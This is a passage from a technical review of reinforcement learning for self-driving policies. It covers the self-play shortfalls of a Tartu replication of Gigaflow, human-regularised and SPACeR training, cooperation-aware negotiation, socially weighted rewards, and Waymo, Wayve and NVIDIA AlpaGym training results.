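Turning from the correct lane probably emerged because the reward supports it indirectly. The simulator plans each route along legal connections between lanes, and a car must pass within 3 metres of every waypoint to be rewarded. Turning from the wrong lane also means cutting across other cars. But the policy only partly learned the rule. It usually changed lane almost immediately before right turns, but waited until one to three seconds before left turns. At 50 km/h that is 14 to 42 metres, which gives a driver in the next lane little warning.

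The right-of-way rule did not emerge. The car on the main road, which has right of way, gave way in 37 of the 63 scenes, close to the half expected by chance. When the researchers hid the stop lines, only one outcome changed, and it moved closer to what the law requires, so there is no sign that the policy used the lines.

This is to be expected from self-play, because either car going first is an equilibrium, as in a merge, and this reward doesn't favour the legal order. Copies of a single policy can settle the order by speed, angle or anything else they both observe, and none of the 63 meetings ended in a collision. Under traffic law, the sign sets the order, and a human driver in Tartu would expect the car to obey it.

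Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a walking pedestrian as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85 per cent. This is generous because the simulated pedestrians never slow down or turn back, so the space behind one is always safe by the time the car arrives. A real pedestrian who notices the car may hesitate or step back into that space. The walking tests therefore show mainly that the policy can predict a fixed path. The learned pedestrians that Chang and colleagues trained in SHRED would respond to the car.

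The 39 per cent for waiting pedestrians is harder to interpret. The reward has no term for letting someone cross. The policy may have stopped because people beside the road in training were often about to walk out, but the study doesn't test this.

### Collisions and the cooperation of others

The researchers also recorded which cars collided during the last tenth of the Transformer's training. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1. If cars meet at random, such pairs make up 19 per cent of all pairs, so they collided about four times as often as other pairs. On the same assumption, cars with weights below 0.1 meet each other in 1 per cent of pairs, but these pairs made up 8 per cent of the collisions.

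These figures confirm that reward conditioning produced reckless drivers, as the designers intended. Part of the difference may come from how crashes are counted, because only cars with a weight below 0.5 stay in the episode after a crash and can crash again.

More troublingly, when the other car had a low collision weight, cars with a high weight collided about as often as cars with a moderate one. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers, which is true when a car is hit from behind at a red light. But the collision counts also fit the possibility that the high-weight cars failed to learn defensive driving, such as leaving more room or slowing earlier. The Transformer can't observe other cars' weights and has no memory, so it can't use a car's earlier behavior to predict whether that car will drive recklessly.

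Which of them is right matters when the car shares the road with drivers that don't use the same policy. Suppose the host is waiting on a side road in Tartu and has learned that cars on the main road give way more often than not. It pulls out in front of a human driver, who has right of way and expects it to wait. A copy of the policy would react at its next decision, a tenth of a second later. A human driver who takes a full second to react at 50 km/h would travel about 12 metres further than the copy before braking. Driving that is safe among copies can therefore cause a crash with a human driver, even when both drive as they normally do.

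The CARLA tests show some signs of this reliance. Of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles, two happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop and three happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane. It also got stuck after pulling out to pass a vehicle when another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved aside. The evidence from Waymax is less clear. Of 56 failures the researchers examined, 14 per cent were collisions with a vehicle that had braked, and in 11 per cent the host moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. About a third did not involve other drivers, because the host hit the edge of the road. Another fifth began with a vehicle appearing in front of the host or inside it.

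*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found a gap between learned traffic and IDM traffic that shows the same pattern more sharply, because at every stage of training, a planner trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions in traffic made up of similar planners.

Gigaflow's designers added inattentive and randomly braking cars to prevent this reliance, because they wanted a driver that "does not require cooperation of other traffic participants to ensure safety". The Tartu training varies its drivers by randomizing their reward weights. Even a reckless car is therefore still pursuing its own rewards, which makes it more predictable than a car that brakes for no reason.

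### Why the policies fell short of Gigaflow

The Tartu project changed many things at once, so its results can rule out some simple explanations for the gap but can't show how much each remaining explanation contributes.

Each Tartu network is about a fifth the size of the network that drives in Gigaflow, which has half of Gigaflow's 6 million parameters. The researchers' figure of a tenth is based on all 6 million. Larger networks made little difference in preliminary experiments. This is some evidence against size as the main cause, though a larger network may need more experience before it does better.

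The training runs differed more in experience than in network size. Gigaflow trained for a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds. The replication used steps of 0.1 seconds and trained the Deep Sets network for about 200 billion of them and the Transformer for about 18 billion. Gigaflow's cars merged reliably in its bottleneck test only after 100 billion steps, so the Transformer may have stopped training well before comparable skills appeared. Yet it outperformed the Deep Sets network in Waymax with a tenth of the experience, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Attention probably helped, as it did in V-Max. A fair comparison of the two designs would need equal experience, but Sisask and colleagues gave them equal computing time.

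Familiarity with the maps matters in CARLA, where Gigaflow had trained on variants of the test towns. The Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns that they had room to complete, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such turns in training. But unfamiliar maps can't explain the difference between the two projects in Waymax, because neither trained on its maps and the Transformer still collided five times as often as Gigaflow.

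The missing stop-line penalty can hardly have caused the gap in the Waymax results, because those measures don't count stop signs or red lights. It is a likely cause of the stop-sign violations in CARLA. Gigaflow committed almost none, but its paper is inconsistent about whether running a stop sign was penalised. The main text includes penalties for running red lights or stop signs, while the detailed list of rewards includes only red lights. If Gigaflow did penalise running stop signs, that is enough to explain the difference. If it did not, its policy learned to stop at them without that penalty, and it is unclear why the Tartu policies didn't.

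The physics also differed. Gigaflow's policy chooses changes in acceleration, while the Tartu policies choose an acceleration and a steering angle directly. Sisask and colleagues limited tyre grip because cars in early experiments took sharp bends at impossible speeds. They also varied each car's response to steering and throttle by up to 10 per cent without telling the policy. Without that variation, cars often steered too much or too little in CARLA, and the policies made no meaningful progress. This is the study's clearest evidence that a single design choice mattered. It explains why the policies work in CARLA at all, but not why they do worse than Gigaflow.

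The test settings add another uncertainty. The researchers set every reward weight to its maximum except the one for preferred lane position. Because the simulator draws the weights independently, only about one car in three million would have had all six main weights in the top tenth of their ranges during training. The networks may still perform well with this combination, since the rate of hitting the road edge hardly changed once the road-edge weight exceeded 0.25. But a policy tested at the extreme of its training range could drive worse than it would with moderate weights. Gigaflow's long test, by contrast, used a mid-range comfort weight.

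Missing features and software bugs may also be causes. Yin and colleagues, who built Pictura on the same software, found that it lacked several of Gigaflow's features and had to add them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that each round of bug fixes in their simulator also improved the benchmark scores. An experiment to separate these causes would train on CARLA's maps with the Tartu code, then change the network, the amount of training and the physics one at a time. At eight to ten days per run, this would take months on a single graphics processor.

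### The proposed repairs, and why yielding is hard to reward

Sisask and colleagues propose training larger networks for longer and teaching traffic rules explicitly. More training might reduce collisions and contact with the road edge. It seems less likely to fix the right-of-way problem, because once copies of a policy follow a workable order, keeping that order does not reduce their reward.

Some rules are easy to add to the reward. The researchers suggest a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, and another for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car used to get there. The second penalty would close the loophole, but it would need an exception for cars that entered on green and are still clearing the junction. The researchers would also have to train their policies with hidden objects and detection errors, since the policies have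 so far received exact positions for everything nearby.

Yielding is harder, and the researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Suppose car A is on the main road, 40 metres from a junction and travelling at 10 m/s, so it will arrive in four seconds. Car B pulls out of the side road and clears A's path three seconds later. Most drivers would say B should have waited, but the cars did not collide and A may not have braked, so a penalty for making A brake could miss this case. It would also penalise B when A slows down for another reason, such as turning off before the junction.

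A penalty for clearing the path less than two seconds ahead of A would apply to B here, but it would apply equally if A had been about to turn off before reaching B. A penalty for not stopping at the line would be simple to compute but wrong for a give-way line, since the car would have to stop even on an empty road.

B fails to yield if its decision forces A to change its driving, which depends on what A would have done if B had waited. A simulator can estimate that by copying the scene, holding B at the line and comparing A's two paths. The extra simulation takes computing time, and the designer still has to choose how much delay counts as a failure to yield. In self-play, A is learning too. If A has learned to slow down at every side road in case someone pulls out, it slows down in both versions, so B is not penalised for pushing in.

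For behaviour like this, Sisask and colleagues suggest adding recorded human driving to self-play, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

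## Sharing the road with drivers who are not copies of the policy

A policy trained by self-play can drive perfectly among copies of itself and still crash into human drivers, because the copies may follow a different convention from people. For example, parked cars on a hill may leave room for only one car at a time. If a car going up and a car coming down reach the narrow stretch together, each can go or wait. The scores below are invented for illustration, with the uphill car's score first.

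| | Downhill car goes | Downhill car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Uphill car goes | −10, −10 (crash) | 1, 0.8 |
| Uphill car waits | 0.8, 1 | 0, 0 (standoff) |

Two conventions are stable here. If downhill cars always wait, uphill cars do best to go, and a downhill car that went anyway would score −10 instead of 0.8. The opposite convention, in which uphill cars always wait, is just as stable and gives the same total score.

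Which one self-play reaches depends on chance. Suppose uphill cars go with probability $p$. A downhill car scores $1 - 11p$ on average if it goes and $0.8p$ if it waits, so going is better only when $p$ is below about 8.5 per cent. The same threshold applies to uphill cars, based on how often downhill cars go. Early in training, when both sides often go and crash, both learn to wait more. Once one side goes less than 8.5 per cent of the time, the other side does better by going, which gives the first side even more reason to wait.

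Suppose the copies settle on "downhill first", while local drivers let the uphill car go first. Among copies, a car scores 0.9 on average and never crashes. When the policy meets a human driver, both cars go if the policy is driving downhill, and both wait if it is driving uphill. If the two cases are equally common, its average score is −5. Real drivers can brake late or wave the other car through, so most of these meetings would not end in a crash. But the training scores would not reveal the problem. A less artificial example is the Tartu policy, whose copies avoided each other without following the right-of-way rule.

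In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against a stranger as against its own copy. This guarantee does not apply to driving, because drivers have partly shared interests.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that self-play gives cars no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other, and that copies of a policy may learn to drive closer together than human reaction times allow.

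### Human-regularised PPO

Their remedy, human-regularised PPO, has two stages. They first trained a policy $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on 200 nine-second Waymo scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. They then trained a second policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for departing from $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

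Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, so $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}$ is the PPO objective with its sign reversed. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the cloned driver's for the same observation. If the cloned driver waits with probability 0.9 on the way downhill, the divergence is 1.76 when the policy waits with probability 0.1 and 0.04 when it waits with probability 0.8.

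The weight $\lambda$ sets how much human likeness counts relative to reward, from 0, which is ordinary self-play, to 1, which is pure imitation and makes the policy inherit the cloned driver's mistakes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used 0.06 for their main comparison. A small weight can be enough to determine which convention the policy learns, because both conventions earn the same reward. It may not be enough to reverse a convention that the copies already follow, since the first car to change would crash. The penalty therefore has to apply from the start of training.

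The only reward was 1 point for reaching the recorded destination, and cars that crashed or left the road were removed from the scene. On the training scenes, the penalty for driving differently from the cloned driver reduced the average deviation from the recorded human positions by about 60 per cent. About the same share of cars reached their goals, but slightly more left the road. Stronger penalties caused even more cars to leave the road, because the policy copied more of the cloned driver's errors.

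To test the policies with unfamiliar drivers, Cornelisse and Vinitsky had each policy control one car while the other cars replayed recorded human driving. On the training scenes, the ordinary self-play policy's collision rate rose from 4 per cent among copies of itself to 24 per cent among the replayed drivers. The regularised policy's rate rose from 3 to 10 per cent. The table gives the results on 10,000 new scenes.

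| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed humans | Goals reached among replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Regularised self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |
| Regularised, trained among replayed humans | 10.3% | 11.4% | 73% |

Replayed cars cannot react, so some of these collisions are not evidence about conventions. But the two self-play policies faced the same recordings, and the penalty nearly halved the collision rate. This only reduced it to the cloned driver's rate, though the regularised policy reached far more goals. Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play is better than training directly among the recordings. That is true for goals reached, but the policy trained among the recordings (last row) had fewer collisions with replayed humans.

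These results are now mainly of historical interest. The simulator ran at about 2,000 steps a second, which limited training to 140 million steps over five days, and the policies were still improving when training ended.

### A stronger reference model: SPACeR

*SPACeR* (2025) replaces the cloned driver with CAT-K, a traffic model trained on Waymo's full set of recordings and about 50 times the size of the policy. At each decision, CAT-K predicts how likely each road user is to make each of 200 short movements. The policy chooses from the same 200 movements, so its probabilities can be compared directly with CAT-K's.

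The reference model affects training in two ways. The policy's reward includes $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, which is higher for movements that are likely under CAT-K. The training objective also subtracts $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the two policies in the opposite order from human-regularised PPO. SPACeR's order gives a larger penalty for actions that people almost never take. For example, if people reverse out of a narrow gap once in 1,000 meetings and the policy does so once in ten, the divergence is 0.37 in SPACeR's order and 0.10 in the order that Cornelisse and Vinitsky used. Their order gives a larger penalty when the policy never does something people often do.

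The SPACeR team trained on 10,000 scenes for a billion steps, which took one or two days on a single GPU. They scored the traffic's realism using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge method. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716, SPACeR 0.741 and CAT-K itself 0.766. SPACeR's traffic ran nearly ten times as fast as CAT-K's and, according to the team, had fewer collisions.

The SPACeR policy reached 0.732 even with a small reference model that scored only 0.636, probably because the policy also learned from its own driving. When the researchers tested the two anchoring terms separately, the divergence improved realism more than the reward for likely movements, which made the traffic less varied. With both terms in place, removing the reward for reaching a goal made the traffic even more realistic.

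A realism score is an imperfect measure of good driving. In one scene, the recorded car crossed the kerb as it turned into a car park, while the simulated car drove straight on and stayed on the road. The simulated car scored badly on staying within the map because it had not crossed the kerb as the recorded car did.

The team also used SPACeR's cars as traffic for testing 38 other planners, including self-play policies and IDM drivers. The planners' scores in SPACeR traffic agreed less with their scores in replayed traffic than their scores in CAT-K traffic did. The team takes this as evidence that SPACeR's cars react more realistically. Reactive traffic should change the scores, but so would unrealistic traffic, so this result alone does not show which traffic is more realistic. The test scored the planners, so it does not show how safely a SPACeR policy would drive among people.

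### Thirty minutes of human data and 20 billion steps

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) returns to the small cloned driver and tests how much human data it needs. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained cloned drivers on 10 minutes to 30 hours of human driving, then used each as the reference for 20 billion steps of self-play (about 63 years of experience). The reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

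The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes. All columns except the first show results from tests among replayed humans. The last column gives the share of drives that reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road. The bottom row shows an imitation model from the same family as CAT-K.

| Human driving imitated | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Successful drives |
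|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the policy left the road more than twice as often as the one without human data, so the share of successful drives hardly changed. Ten minutes of data made the overall result worse. The differences in at-fault collisions between 30 minutes and 30 hours of data are within the margin of error.

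With human data, the collisions were also less severe. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), a level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent.

The "thirty minutes" figure covers only the driving that the reference policy imitates. The self-play scenes also take their maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings. This information is much easier to collect than good examples of driving, but it still has to be collected, and it makes the simulated traffic more realistic from the start.

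Some of the improvement probably comes from slower driving rather than from learning human conventions. Because of discounting, the policy without human data hurried to its goals, finishing in 38 steps on average, against 64 with human data. Its average distance from the recorded human position was 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres sideways. Human data reduced the error along the road to 5.6 metres. A car that arrives several seconds early may crash in replayed traffic whatever convention it follows. A reward that discouraged haste might therefore achieve part of the same improvement, and testing one would show how much comes from learning human conventions.

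The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and more data did not raise it further. In SPACeR's experiments, a cloned driver trained on Waymo's much larger training set had raised realism by only 0.006. The 2026 policies trained for 20 times as many steps, but the two projects also differed in their simulators and actions, so it is unclear why the simple method worked so much better the second time.

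Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also trained policies directly among replayed recordings of human drivers. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tests with the recordings, fewer than any self-play policy. They collided in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of tests with copies of themselves, however, because they had adapted to traffic that never reacts. The regularised self-play policies did reasonably well in both settings.

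In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the regularised policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. The researchers attribute some of these collisions to replayed cars that cut in and left almost no way to avoid a crash. They used recorded cars and IDM cars in place of human drivers, and regard performance on real roads as an open question.

### When the other driver's willingness to cooperate is hidden

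Imitating human data teaches a policy what drivers usually do, but the driver it meets may be unusually patient or pushy. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) therefore had their policy keep a running estimate of how cooperative each driver was. Suppose half of all drivers are cooperative, and a cooperative driver eases off within a second with probability 0.8, while an uncooperative one does with probability 0.2. If the car behind the gap eases off within a second, the chance that its driver is cooperative rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Bouton and colleagues report fewer deadlocks than with methods that plan each merge as it happens.

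*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) studies a harder version of the narrow-street meeting. Two cars approach each other between parked cars, with gaps on both sides to pull into. Neither has priority, and they cannot communicate. Several times a second, each car chooses whether to drive on, pull over or stop in the lane, and conventional controllers handle the steering and braking. The time between decisions varies at random, so neither car can predict when the other will next decide.

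Each car has a cooperativeness $c$ between 0 and 0.5, which the other car cannot observe. When the cars are within 80 metres of each other, the reward per step is

$$r = \frac{(1-c)\,v_{\text{own}} + c\,v_{\text{other}}}{10}$$

with speeds in metres per second. A car with $c = 0$ earns 0.8 points per step for driving at 8 m/s past a waiting car, and nothing for waiting while the other drives past. With $c = 0.3$, it earns 0.56 for going and 0.24 for waiting, and with $c = 0.5$ it earns 0.4 either way. Getting through earns a further 8 points, while a collision costs at least 3.

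Their algorithm, discrete asymmetric soft actor-critic (DASAC), is a version of centralised training with decentralised execution:

1. The critic estimates the return of each of the three actions. During training, it receives the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration as well as the host's own observation.
2. DASAC converts these estimates into probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is an action's estimated return. The temperature $\alpha$ keeps some probability on the second-best option, so the policy doesn't commit to one solution too early.
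3. The policy learns to reproduce these probabilities from its own sensor readings alone. It can allow for the other car's cooperativeness only as far as that car's movements reveal it.

Training starts with six parked cars on each side and later adds more, which leaves fewer gaps.

In self-play, both cars got through in 99.09 per cent of trials, compared with 97.3 per cent for a deep Q-network and 96.4 per cent for the better of two rule-based drivers. The rule-based drivers failed mostly when the street looked nearly the same from both ends and both cars made the same choice. The learned policies usually broke these ties, apparently by responding to small differences in how the other car moved.

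The researchers then paired policies from different training runs. If each run had learned its own arbitrary convention, these pairs should have done much worse, but they got through in 99.05 per cent of trials. This is good evidence against the problem in the hill example. However, the runs may all have learned the same convention because they shared an algorithm, a reward and a set of streets, none of which the policy shares with human drivers.

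In *Learning to Model Diverse Driving Behaviors in Highly Interactive Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) found much less robustness in a similar test with a different simulator and direct control of steering and throttle. They varied how heavily the other car weighted its own progress. A version of PPO with a centralised critic succeeded in 33 to 99 per cent of meetings on the easiest road, depending on that weight, and in at most 28 per cent on the hardest.

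The new policy trained among cars with a range of weights. It succeeded in 68 to 95 per cent of encounters on the easiest road and 35 to 70 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest road, it succeeded in 43 to 49 per cent of encounters with cars driven by three standard algorithms that it had not trained with. Variety in training therefore seems to help with unfamiliar cars, although one of the standard algorithms did better than the new policy against two of the six driving styles on the hardest road.

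*Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a planner for narrow-lane driving that adjusts how assertively it drives, and reports a test on a real vehicle. The researchers say the planner generalised well, but a test of this kind can't establish how often it would fail.

### Rewards that include other drivers' outcomes

The cooperativeness $c$ is one way to make a car's reward depend on how others fare. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, use a formula based on social value orientation, a measure of selfishness from psychology:

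$$R_i = r_i\cos\phi + r_{-i}\sin\phi$$

Here $r_i$ is the car's own reward and $r_{-i}$ is the combined reward of the others. The car's objective includes only its own reward at $\phi = 0°$, only the others' reward at 90°, and both with equal weight at 45°. Suppose that slowing down to let someone merge lowers the car's reward by 0.2 and raises the other driver's by 0.5. Slowing down increases the weighted sum if $0.5\sin\phi$ exceeds $0.2\cos\phi$, which is true for any angle above about 22°.

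Valiente and colleagues then separate the others into two groups:

$$R_i = r_i\cos\phi + \left(R_i^{\text{AV}}\sin\theta + R_i^{\text{HV}}\cos\theta\right)\sin\phi$$

In this literature, AV means autonomous vehicle and HV means human-driven vehicle, not host vehicle. A second angle, $\theta$, sets how the car divides its concern between the two groups. Concern for people is called "sympathy", and concern for other autonomous cars is called "cooperation".

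Valiente and colleagues want autonomous cars to influence human drivers as well as make room for them. In one example, a human driver needs to join a busy motorway. One autonomous car slows down and holds back the aggressive drivers behind it, while others speed up to open a gap. If all the autonomous cars were selfish, the merging driver would have to hope that a person let them in, or force their way across. Valiente and colleagues argue that people differ too much in their willingness to help for anyone to rely on it. They also argue that very cautious autonomous cars confuse the drivers behind them, and that other drivers learn to take advantage of these cars.

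But the car that holds back traffic cannot reliably predict how the drivers behind it will respond. One may brake gently, and another swerve into the next lane just as the merging car arrives. Valiente and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative actions often bring higher rewards but make a crash more likely when the cooperation fails, so they add a check that masks high-risk actions. They also warn that models of drivers learned from traffic without autonomous cars may not apply once those cars are present. For example, if drivers learn that an autonomous car always makes room, more of them may push in.

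Someone also has to decide what the common good is. A reward based on speed counts a ten-second delay the same for someone on the way to hospital as for anyone else, and the delayed drivers have not agreed to the trade. The problem is more serious when the angle $\theta$ is 90°, because the car then ignores people's outcomes and helps only other autonomous cars. A company could therefore use the same formula to favour its own fleet.

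Making room for others is easier to defend when the host and its passengers bear most of the burden than when the host slows down third parties. Evidence from simulated drivers is weak for the more ambitious kind of influence, because the effect depends entirely on how real people react. Valiente and colleagues say that real roads require more study. One safe way to begin would be to have people drive alongside the policies in virtual reality, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest for testing their own.

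## Reinforcement learning in the training of commercial driving systems

Most companies that have described how they train their driving systems first train them to imitate human drivers and then improve them with reinforcement learning. Two earlier experiments help explain this choice. In 2018, the British company Wayve let a car learn on a real road without demonstrations, and in 2022, researchers at Waymo and Google measured what reinforcement learning adds to imitation.

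### Wayve's car that learned from its safety driver

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a two-seat electric car to follow its lane on 250 metres of private road. The policy's inputs were the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and its outputs were a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Without discounting, the return is the distance the car covers before the driver intervenes, so the method needs no map or measurement of lane position.

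The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), trains a critic to estimate the return of each action and a policy to output the action with the highest estimated return. During training, the software added random noise to the policy's output to vary the car's actions. After each episode, the onboard computer made 250 updates from stored experience in about 25 seconds while the safety driver moved the car back to the centre of the lane.

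| Policy | Training on the road | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| DDPG with raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
| DDPG with compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

In the last version, a separate network learned to compress each image into a few numbers. The table gives each method's best result on one short road, so it doesn't show how reliable the methods are. The policy learned nothing about traffic, because the safety driver could cancel an episode when another driver wanted to use the road.

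Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the policy improves, because interventions become rare. A car that averages 30 km/h and needs help once every 3,000 km would drive for 100 hours between interventions. Mobileye's argument about rare accidents is stronger here than in simulation, because nobody can safely make dangerous situations more common on a real road. The reward also favours avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain.

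About a year later, Wayve used behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, to train a policy that followed a route map through complex urban scenes, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023).

### Waymo's test on the hardest scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined both methods, using more than 160,000 km of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises

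$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected return in simulation, and the second is behaviour cloning on the recordings $D$. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but in unfamiliar situations the policy depends mainly on the reward.

The reward covers only safety. At each step, the host vehicle loses up to 1 point as its distance from the nearest vehicle falls from 1 metre to zero. It also loses 1 point at the edge of the road, and 2 points a metre or more beyond it. The reward has no term for progress, so a car alone on the road would lose no points by standing still. The policy has to learn from the imitation term to make progress and obey traffic lights.

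The researchers trained a classifier to find hard scenes by predicting in which ten-second recordings one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss. They trained the policies below on the hardest 10 per cent of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
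| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined method | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in simulation to produce drives that resemble the recorded ones. On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often. Over all scenes it failed slightly more often, though the difference was only about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, so some of its advantage on hard scenes may come from slower driving. In a separate experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little loss of safety.

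Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. Closed-loop imitation clipped something in 16 failures and left the road in 8, while the combined method clipped something in 8 and left the road in 2. But in 15 of the combined method's failures, a replayed road user hit the host vehicle after the host had departed from the recording, compared with 6 for imitation. Real drivers would have avoided some of those crashes, so replayed traffic probably understates the combined method's benefit. Straying into another lane caused another 7 of the combined method's failures and none of imitation's, possibly because the reward had no term for lanes.

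### Pretrain on recordings, then improve in closed loop

Lu and colleagues alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning throughout training, but many newer systems finish imitation learning first. A pretrained policy can already drive, so training doesn't waste compute on simulating camera images for random steering, and the policy is less likely to learn to stay parked. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy preserves driving behavior that the reward doesn't cover.

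*AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in an NVIDIA driving competition, describes a typical setup. The developers froze an imitation policy with 48.3 million parameters, added 0.54 million new ones, and trained only the new parameters and a critic, using PPO in 1,761 simulated scenes. The objective included a KL penalty like the one in human-regularised PPO.

Closed-loop training does not require reinforcement learning. *OPTED* (2026) cites RoaD, for example, which turns the policy's own simulated drives into demonstrations for supervised training. Closed-loop training can improve a policy substantially. In *Lao Siji* (2026), post-training raised the score of the driving model shipped with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, from 0.377 to 0.907 in 433 scenes of NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. Post-training on recordings alone reached 0.766 with the same software around the model,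 so closed-loop training added about 0.14. It added about 0.32 when the car followed the model's raw plan without that software. The model's score on another benchmark, Odyssey, also rose from 11.2 to 49.4, so the model had not merely adapted to one simulator. These figures don't establish that reinforcement learning is better than other closed-loop methods.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that the share of AlpaSim scenes in which its model left the road fell from 24 to 12 per cent after reinforcement learning. That rate was still far too high for the model to drive alone.

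### Alpamayo and AlpaGym

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take camera images, write a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and output a trajectory of about six seconds. NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, an open-source training framework released in 2026, improves such a model as follows:

1. AlpaSim reconstructs a recorded street in 3D and sends the policy camera images, the host's motion and the route. The policy returns a trajectory, the simulator moves the host, and the exchange repeats until the drive ends.
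2. AlpaGym calculates a reward from the simulator's measurements. In a worked example, NVIDIA gives progress a weight of 1, a collision −10, leaving the road −5 and distance from the recorded path −0.01.
3. The training algorithm compares several drives through the same scene, which differ because the policy chooses its actions partly at random.
4. It makes the actions from the better drives more probable, and the simulator continues with the updated policy.

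The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for language models. PPO needs a critic to forecast the return, and for a model with 10 billion parameters, that could mean training a second very large network. GRPO uses the group's average instead. In its standard form, the advantage of drive $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

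where $r_i$ is the drive's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, and ignore the small distance term. The table shows two invented groups of four drives.

| Group | Drive | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With failures | Covers 90% of the route | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| | Covers 60% | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| | Leaves the road after 80% | −4.2 | −0.27 |
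| | Crashes after 50% | −9.5 | −1.52 |
| Without failures | Covers 90% | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| | Covers 80% | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| | Covers 70% | 0.7 | −0.45 |
| | Covers 60% | 0.6 | −1.34 |

Training encourages the slow, safe drive in the first group, but in the second discourages it almost as strongly as it discourages a crash in the first. Once most groups contain no failure, the updates therefore mainly favour progress. A larger crash penalty would hardly help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the increase. In a group of four, no drive can have an advantage below −1.73, however large the penalty. The penalty for departing from the pretrained policy limits the shift towards hasty driving but doesn't remove its cause.

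A reward built on simulator measurements also inherits their errors. The organisers of NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) had to re-evaluate the entries in October after finding that the simulator wrongly recorded failures for the car's sideways position. In training, an error like this would teach the policy to avoid good driving.

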